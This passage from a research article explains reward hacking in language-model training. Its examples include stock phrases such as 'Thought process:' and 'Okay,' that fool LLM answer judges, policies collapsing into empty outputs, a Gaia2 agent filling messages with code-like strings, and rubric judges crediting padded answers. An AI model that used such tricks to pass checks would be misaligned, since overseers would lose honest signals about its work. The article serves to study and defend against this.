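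| General-verifier | 66.8% | 8.3% | 55.2% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

Banning these ten responses would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for similar phrases and found some that also worked. When the response was "Let's do this step by step.", GPT-4o accepted it 50.0 percent of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A list of banned phrases would need constant additions, as blocklists on social platforms do.

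### When a fake answer pays

A simple calculation shows when training will favour such a phrase. Suppose the judge accepts the phrase on a share a of the problems and accepts the policy's real attempts on a share p. If a share q of all outputs consists of the phrase, the average reward is qa + (1 − q)p. The phrase then beats the average by

a − [qa + (1 − q)p] = (1 − q)(a − p)

Under an algorithm such as GRPO, the phrase should therefore tend to spread if a is greater than p.

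Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.6 percent of a set of MATH problems before training. The Qwen2.5-72B judge accepted "Thought process:" on 87.8 percent of MATH problems, so on problems like these the phrase would pay better than trying to solve them. With GPT-4o as the judge, it would earn only 22.3 percent and should die out. (These figures come from different samples of problems, and Zhao and colleagues' failed run used other questions, so the comparison is only rough.)

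GPT-4o could still be exploitable as a judge on harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 0.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems before training, while GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as an answer on 15.3 percent of a larger set of AIME problems. With exact matching, always answering 204 would pass on about 0.1 percent, so even a model as weak as Qwen2.5-7B would score higher by trying to solve the problems.

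### Size, reasoning and the question in the prompt

A larger judge does not reliably accept fewer fake responses. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest fake responses, but its verdicts on real ones hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate of accepting fake responses rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 to 14 billion, and increased at 32 and 72 billion.

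Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response. Removing the question from the prompt gave this some support. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate of wrong acceptance fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of more general questions. Removing the question can also make a judge less accurate on general questions, because whether two answers mean the same thing often depends on the question.

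The prompt may also explain why Huang and colleagues got such a different result for the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 1.2 percent of fake answers in their tests. Their usual prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A judge's robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

Asking the judge to reason first gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered the average rate of wrong acceptance from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter judge. The increase fits the idea that a fake answer can misdirect a judge's reasoning. But the larger judge accepted most of the fakes when it gave only one-word verdicts, so direct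 verdicts alone do not make a judge robust, and xVerify's training probably matters more.

### A repaired judge and newer tests

To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 examples of responses that a larger model had marked right or wrong. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. In a typical one, GPT-4o mini wrote that solving the problem required finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

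The repaired judge accepted the fake responses 0.1 percent of the time on average, and accepted no single response more than 2.9 percent of the time on any set of questions. None of the ten test responses had appeared in the added examples. The repaired judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as a judge trained without the fragments.

The repair should also be compared with that other judge, because training on the original 160,000 examples had already cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of wrong acceptance from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Adding the fragments cut the average further, to 0.1 percent, and the worst case from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

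Training on the fragments made less difference against new strings. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, collected strings that general-purpose judges accepted and tried them on other judges. They counted a failure if at least one string led a judge to accept a problem it had previously rejected. This standard is harsh because each judge faced many strings. On MATH, the judge trained with the fragments failed on 9.6 percent of problems, compared with 10.8 percent for the judge trained without them. The rates were similarly close on the other three sets, where both judges failed on between about 2 and 9 percent of problems.

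Li and colleagues also tested judges from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. These judges are newer than most of those in the earlier papers, though well behind the strongest models of late 2026. When the researchers replaced wrong answers to MATH problems with just "Okay,", Qwen3-30B accepted 85 percent of the replacements.

They then used Qwen3-30B as the only source of reward for a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters. In 5 of 10 runs on MATH, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 outputs, which Li and colleagues count as a collapse. The same happened in 3 of 10 runs on GSM8K. Nobody had shown the policy any of the strings. It found an even simpler trick, and 88 percent of the wrong acceptances were for empty outputs. (After further training on the strings, the judge caused no collapses in another 20 runs.)

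A policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the same judge less, producing 96, 164 and 191 wrong acceptances in three runs. The comparison of a and p would predict this, because a policy that can solve more problems gains less from a fake answer. Huang and colleagues' original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted many fakes in tests but caused no visible reward hacking in training, and they thought, by contrast, that the policy might have been too weak to exploit it. Stronger policies may find subtler exploits, but even a weak policy can produce an empty output.

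General-verifier did much worse in Li and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. All five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policy's solutions stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge generated one and accepted it. Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier used the same judge with a larger policy, and only to check answers that the program rejected. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish which of these differences mattered.

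### Exact checks and a judge in Gaia2

Many tasks have no single short answer, but a program may still be able to match parts of the result exactly. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list. If the task is to reply to an email, a program matches the email's identification number to check that the agent replied to the right one. A language-model judge then decides whether the text of the reply is equivalent to the reference text. The verifier also checks that the actions happened in an acceptable order and, where it matters, at the right time.

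On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 percent of those the verifier accepted were successful, and it accepted 95 percent of all successful runs. When the same judge model received all the actions and criteria at once, with no program to do the exact checks, only 53 percent of the runs it accepted were successful.

In reinforcement learning, however, an agent learned to exploit the judge in search tasks, where it looks something up and sends the user the answer. The answer is the only action the verifier compares, and it is free text, so the decision depended mostly on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complicated code. In one message that the judge accepted, the agent said it had found the person with whom the user had the most calendar events, but gave convoluted nested conditions instead of a name.

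Froger and colleagues added another judge check, the same for every task, on the style of the message. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and they saw no further reward hacking. The added check still relies on a judge, so another policy might get past it too.

An exact match on the person's name would have been a much cruder test than the judge's comparison of meaning, but it would have rejected the message full of code. A judge can respond to superficial features of a text despite its broad command of language, while a string match can require a great deal of work from the policy. A check's suitability for training depends on whether an output can pass without that work.

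### The limits of exact matching

Exact matching loses much of its advantage when answers are easy to guess. If 70 percent of the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a policy can earn an average reward of 0.7 by always answering "yes". A policy whose reasoning gives the right answer 60 percent of the time would then earn more by switching to that strategy. Balancing the answers would reduce the average reward for always answering "yes" to 0.5.

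Guessing also affects what training reinforces. If a policy guesses at random among four options and writes 16 answers to a question, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99 percent. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the chance falls to 1.6 percent. Asking for a number instead of offering a choice can therefore make a check harder to pass by guessing.

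The program also has to compare a single final answer with the key. If it searched the whole output instead, a policy could pass every AIME problem by listing all the numbers from 0 to 999.

A correct final answer can also come from unsound reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A program that compares answers accepts the first result and rejects the second. Training on many different problems should discourage this method, because it usually fails, but may reinforce an unsound method that usually works.

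Most of the judges in these studies assessed only the final answer. Huang and colleagues gave theirs just a final answer to compare with the answer key, and another judge, tested by Zhao and colleagues, was prompted to disregard the intermediate steps. Checking the reasoning itself is harder, and a written proof may have no short answer to match.

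## Rewards for mentions and style: rubrics, cited reasons and OpenAI's "goblins"

Some questions, such as how to treat a skin condition, have no single short answer that a program could match, so developers often score the answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their total weight divided by the weight of all the criteria. Many criteria require the answer to contain something, such as three symptoms of a disease. Like a keyword score, such a criterion rewards the presence of something in the text, but it is not a word-based check, because the judge can recognize the symptoms in any wording.

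### Weak and strong rubric judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to use. A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the resulting answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training.

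On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects. The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of human experts on other answers, the panel members and the strong judge all had average F1 scores of about 80 percent. The weak judge was only slightly worse by this standard, scoring 76 percent in medicine and 75 percent in science.

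To follow what happened during training, they had the policy answer 300 test questions in each subject every 25 steps. They then looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose that at step 100 the judge credits ten equally weighted criteria that it did not credit at step 75. If all three panel models reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. A criterion that only two models reject does not count, so the measure probably understates the problem.

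| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise because the judge gives more wrong credits or because the policy earns fewer correct ones. In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy stopped improving. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The panel scored policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters higher, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount.

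Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge after step 200 therefore undid some of the earlier gain, but it did not cause a collapse like the one that followed the planted word "python".

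### What the judges wrongly credited

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

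One criterion in the rubrics, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge would make the first kind of error if it accepted an answer that left out the dilution. It would make the second if it assumed that an answer implied the whole claim, and the third if it accepted any discussion of blood in pregnancy.

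The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. None of these errors depends on a fixed string, unlike those caused by the openers that fooled answer judges. The policy still has to write about the right subject, which may be why it learned something even from the weak judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when to stop training without paying for a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each test question, and calculated how probable those answers would be without the rubric:

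gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if shown it. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked. But this method can't reveal a bad rubric, because the policy writes the comparison answers to satisfy that same rubric.

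### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The medical policy trained with the strong judge still learned to write answers that the panel rated worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

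| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other unwanted content made up only 8.6 percent. The policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to meeting 42.5 percent, but its share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average length of its answers rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

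Criteria for safety warnings, such as advice to consult a doctor, had the largest increase, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can meet these criteria by adding a standard disclaimer, without reasoning about safety.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy met more of the content criteria on a given question, its answer tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The answers apparently became less accurate overall because they made more claims, each with some chance of being wrong. Each added fact could earn credit of its own, unlike the innocent words that spammers added to offset suspicious ones. These findings are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training with a more balanced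 rubric.

The panel's preference for the original model also depends partly on the instructions the panel was given, which were to watch for false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No doctors compared the two models' answers. On HealthBench questions, the panel's overall rating fell by much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

A stronger judge reduced the decline in quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Preventing the rest of the decline would probably require changing the rubrics.

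*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template to earn the reward. This varies which content earns credit, but it does not add the missing penalties for errors and padding.

### Explanations that cite too many facts

Unlike the medical experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment with access rules had an exact measure of quality. The rules allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten facts, including the user's role and the destination. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can calculate exactly which facts determine each decision.

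A set of facts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if removing any fact would make it insufficient. A good explanation cites the facts in a minimal sufficient set and no irrelevant ones. The true reward is an F1 score that combines the share of cited facts that matter with the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites.

One of the flawed verifiers measured only whether the cited facts were sufficient. Adding a fact can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so an explanation that cites everything gets the maximum score. Late in training, the policy explained a blocked email by citing eight facts, of which only three mattered. The flawed verifier scored this explanation 1.00, but its true reward was the harmonic mean of 3/8 and 1, or about 0.55.

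In this run, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905 after the same 150 steps. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the run with the flawed verifier and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a repeat, but the explanations became about ten words shorter. A length limit might have helped with the medical answers, but it would not have caught this padding.

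### Auditing a verifier before training

For their audit before training, Arunkumar and colleagues prepared test explanations for each of 60 cases. Some cited the right facts, half of them, all ten facts or only irrelevant ones. Others gave just the decision, or the wrong decision. They scored these with the flawed and exact verifiers and calculated two numbers:

- Selection error is the chance that the flawed verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A verifier that scores at random has a selection error of 0.5.
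- The signed gap is the flawed verifier's average score minus the average true reward. It is positive if the verifier scores too generously.

The table shows the results for the main types of flawed verifier. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| What the verifier does | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 |
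| Checks only coverage of a minimal set | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact 15 percent of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats some related facts as the same | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to identify cited facts | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 |

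The last three did little or no harm. The verifier that lacked a rule gave scores far below the true reward throughout training, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, which matters more than accurate scores when training compares answers to the same prompt.

The good result with a language model comes from one run, in which the model only identified which facts an explanation cited and a program calculated the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges had to decide whether free text met each criterion, which leaves much more room for error.

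The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but was not the most damaging. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward. Training had no signal on 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore estimated the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a signal

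where b is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first run with the sufficiency verifier, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, very close to the actual 0.204. They had fitted the formula to these runs after training, however, so the match does not show that it can predict new ones.

The formula predicted the size of the damage poorly in a second implementation, which used different software and hardware. For the sufficiency verifier in the first set of runs there, it predicted damage of 0.311, but the actual figure was 0.084. Across ten comparisons in the second implementation, damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original. All ten figures were positive, though three were within two standard errors of zero.

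Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the difference. Neither the number of parameters they trained nor the numerical precision of those parameters explained it. But they found that a weak policy may be unable to exploit the verifier. With one small model, the damage was 0.017, and it rose to 0.087 after more preliminary training on good explanations.

The general pattern carried over. Generous verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error and share of useful steps, and the policies trained with the sufficiency verifier again cited too many facts. The audit may therefore help a developer reject a dangerous verifier, but the developer can't use it to predict how much harm that verifier would do.

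They also tested the padding policy on five public sets of access rules not used in its training. It had the highest average F1 score of the six models they compared, 0.779, because it cited nearly every relevant fact and the irrelevant ones lowered its score only slightly. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but the result shows that an average score can hide padding even when the test has exact answers.

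### Bonuses for words, format and self-praise

A reward can also favour a feature that has nothing to do with the task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The feature could be specific words, a fixed format, or a phrase of blessing or praise for the answer itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could tell when the policy began earning the bonus instead of improving its answers.

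They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical advice. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to add blessings to its responses on the instruction tasks or to use the special format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in the time available.

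On the instruction tasks, exploitation began at about step 116 for the chosen words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. The chosen words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones (odds ratio 1.09), while self-praise was less common (0.53). Similarly, in the arithmetic tasks, a planted phrase that appeared with correct answers could spread along with them.

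The policies also did worse at the tasks when trained with the bonuses than without them. Training without a bonus raised the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 33.3. The score fell to 27.3 with the bonus for words and to 23.7 with the bonus for self-praise. In medicine, the score rose from 42.8 to 44.4 with the word bonus, but to 47.4 without a bonus.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

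OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned bonus for particular words. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in metaphors. This seemed a minor quirk at first, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions under this setting rose by 3,881 percent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

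The instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was increasing it from one release to the next. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher, and did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.

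This reward was a learned preference for a style. It favoured goblins without a keyword rule because creature metaphors often came with the playful writing it was meant to encourage. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, not the chance that a particular goblin would earn a higher score, and OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was. But even a small advantage can make a word more common if it recurs across many tasks.

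OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Creature words still became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion but from a much lower starting point. The habit probably spread through shared parameters, as happened between problems in the multiplication experiment.

Fine-tuning probably spread the habit further. Developers can use outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning, and a model that imitates these examples will use more creature words. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This makes the explanation plausible, but a more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version uses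 the words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a temporary measure, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

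Filtering the data is a word-based check, and it suits this task fairly well because the stored examples do not change in response to the filter. A list that included "frog" would have removed mostly legitimate examples. The filter could not have replaced the change to the reward, because a policy that was still rewarded more for mentioning whimsical creatures could have switched to creatures not on the list.

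## How a model in training differs from a spammer

A policy that switches to creatures missing from a list resembles a spammer who switches to a new spelling of "Viagra". In both cases, the easiest ways to pass the check become more common. But the difficulties involved are very different, and formal models of evasion help to explain why that matters.

### Evasion as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how it works. The spammer gains a fixed amount if a message gets through and pays for every change to it. The best response is to find the cheapest altered message that passes. If x is the original message, x′ the altered one and c the cost of the change, the spammer makes the change only if

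gain from acceptance > c(x, x′)

A spammer can easily add an innocent word to a message, but has no reason to delete the link to the shop, even if that would get the message through, because deleting it would lose the sale.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to the same list. The spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for getting through, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the original spams and all 481 of the padded ones. A filter designed to account for the padding missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. For each incoming message, it calculated which spams the spammer could have turned into that message and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam.

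This filter had to be given the spammer's costs and strategy. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, it still beat naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never settled into fixed strategies. Spammers added certain good words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, dropped them until the filter treated them as innocent again, and then went back to using them.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek removed the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks, another message that passes, and a test account. The spammer starts with the message that passes and moves it closer to the ideal one, removing any difference between the two if the message still passes without it, and replacing two differences with one wherever that works.

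Lowd and Meek proved that this search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changed words. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, at least one of its changes would have to be worth more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the search could still replace those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek tried the search on the Hotmail filters from their good-word experiments. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median result was 23 changed words after 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes, and 10 changed words after 119,000 for maximum entropy. These figures exclude searches that failed at the start, which averaged 16 percent for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy across three word lists. They also proved that finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision may take an impractical amount of computing. A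 spammer can therefore find a small change that gets a message past a filter without understanding how the filter works.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same rule to people who want a favourable decision. Its example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books that nobody reads. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so the gain from getting in is 2. Suppose each book costs 0.02 on this scale. A school that wants families who already own more than 100 books must then ask for 200. A family with 100 would have to spend exactly 2 on the rest, so it has nothing to gain and doesn't buy them. A family with 101 gets in by spending 1.98 on 99 useless books.

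Hardt and colleagues showed how to calculate a nearly optimal rule efficiently for costs of this simple kind, although for costs in general even a good approximation can be impractical to compute. They also tested their method against simulated spammers, using 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assigned a high cost to removing a link or phone number and a low cost to changing the length. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers altered their reviews only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

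### Gaming and real improvement

Some people respond to a test by getting better at what it measures. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response "gaming" if it changes only the prediction, and "improvement" if it also changes the true quality. In its example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who respond to this rule become better programmers if contributing teaches them to program. But if skilled people contribute more only because they are already skilled, an unskilled applicant can add contributions without learning anything.

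Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that leads to improvement is as hard as working out which features cause the quality. But the rule can measure a symptom of the quality instead of a cause, as long as acquiring the quality takes less effort than faking the symptom.

Exact answer matching works this way when the easiest way to get the number right is to solve the problem. A looser check may be easier to pass without solving it. Moya and colleagues cite a study in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the response gave each example the right label. The trained models often skipped the rule and listed the labels.

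### The cost of drifting from the starting model

Typing a keyword costs a policy nothing in itself. Its main cost is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing output y, π(y) the policy's probability, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

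The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum measures the drift, and is zero if the policy has not changed. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes J. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β [log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Therefore

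π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula, now used in language models, to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

Suppose the starting model writes a trigger in one output in 1,000. Outputs with the trigger get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. If β is 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the trigger's share becomes 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.999), or 13 percent. If β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share becomes 96 percent. The table also includes a much rarer trigger.

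| β | Factor | Share if initially 1 in 1,000 | Share if initially 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The spammer's rule gives nearly the same turning point. A policy that always writes the more common trigger gains almost 1 in reward and incurs a penalty of β × ln(1,000), or 6.9β. Switching completely is better than not changing if β is below about 0.145, the value at which the formula gives the trigger a share of about one half. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the trigger's rarity, so it only doubles for a trigger that is 1,000 times rarer.

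In practice, rarity gives more protection than the table indicates, because the formula describes the best possible policy, while training has to find the trigger by chance. An output with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 62,500 groups of 16 answers. The values of β don't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation.

A stronger penalty also limits correct answers. If the starting model solved a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a β of 0.2 would limit correct answers to 13 percent of attempts, just as it limits the trigger. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At the strongest, 0.3, the model solved 82.5 percent of the problems in one task within eight attempts, slightly more than the 79.7 percent for a method that rehearses earlier solutions.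 In a mathematical task, it solved only 20.7 percent, against 81.6 percent for the rehearsal method.

Moya and colleagues calculate that, with a penalty of strength β, the drift can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of the starting model's outputs that pass. The probability of a wrong acceptance can't change by more than the square root of half the drift. If p₀ is 0.2, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 means keeping the drift to at most 0.02, which requires a β of 40. At that strength, a reward of 1 would raise an output's relative probability by only 2.5 percent, and the policy would learn almost nothing. This is a worst-case bound, so a weaker penalty may still work on a particular task.

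In the simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*, any penalty weight β above zero prevents wrong answers from taking over completely, but as β approaches zero, they can come arbitrarily close to doing so.

### Payload and feedback

A spammer trying to evade a filter still has to get a message across, and evaders on social platforms had to keep their codes understandable to other people. The problem is worse with a policy in training, because it has nothing to communicate. The KL penalty depends only on how unusual an output is for the starting model, so the policy can earn its reward with text that is useless to everyone. When a small policy trained against the Qwen3-30B judge, most of the outputs the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

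The policy also gets a verdict on every attempt. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that most work on strategic classification assumes people know the rule exactly, then studies people who must estimate it from examples. A policy may also be trained without access to the rule, but it gets many verdicts. In the experiment with the planted keyword, each run produced 500 × 64 × 4 = 128,000 verdicts, slightly more than the median number used in searches against Hotmail's maximum entropy filter.

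An email operator can hide delivery results from spammers or close their test accounts, but a developer can't withhold a check's verdicts from a model in training, because the model learns from them. The model uses those verdicts less efficiently than Lowd and Meek's spammer, who chooses each test message to find an easier way past the filter. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model mostly tries outputs it was already likely to write.

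### Intent, identity and money

Training can produce evasion even when the model has no intent to evade, so a developer can't assume a weak check is safe just because the model has no motive to cheat.

The model's lack of intent also helps whoever designs the check, because basic reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the policy has already written, whereas a spammer can copy a competitor's trick or invent a new spelling. This advantage probably shrinks as models become more capable, since a model that reasons about how a program will check its answer could work out a trigger before trying it.

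Differences in money and identity mostly make a policy harder to deter than a spammer. Some of the most durable anti-spam measures made spammers replace something expensive, such as a bank account. A policy has no account to lose, and the developer pays for the computing power behind each attempt. Threatening to block a user after several failures might deter a person but has no effect on a policy.

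A developer has an advantage over an email provider because it knows which model wrote each output and usually has only one model to deal with. The provider faces thousands of senders at different stages of adapting to its filter, and it can't identify most of them.

### What the starting model already does

A spammer who hears of a new trick can put it in every message the next day, whereas a policy depends much more on its starting model. The formula for the best policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. If correct answers and outputs with a trigger both earn 1, they therefore keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however weak the penalty is. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the same property.

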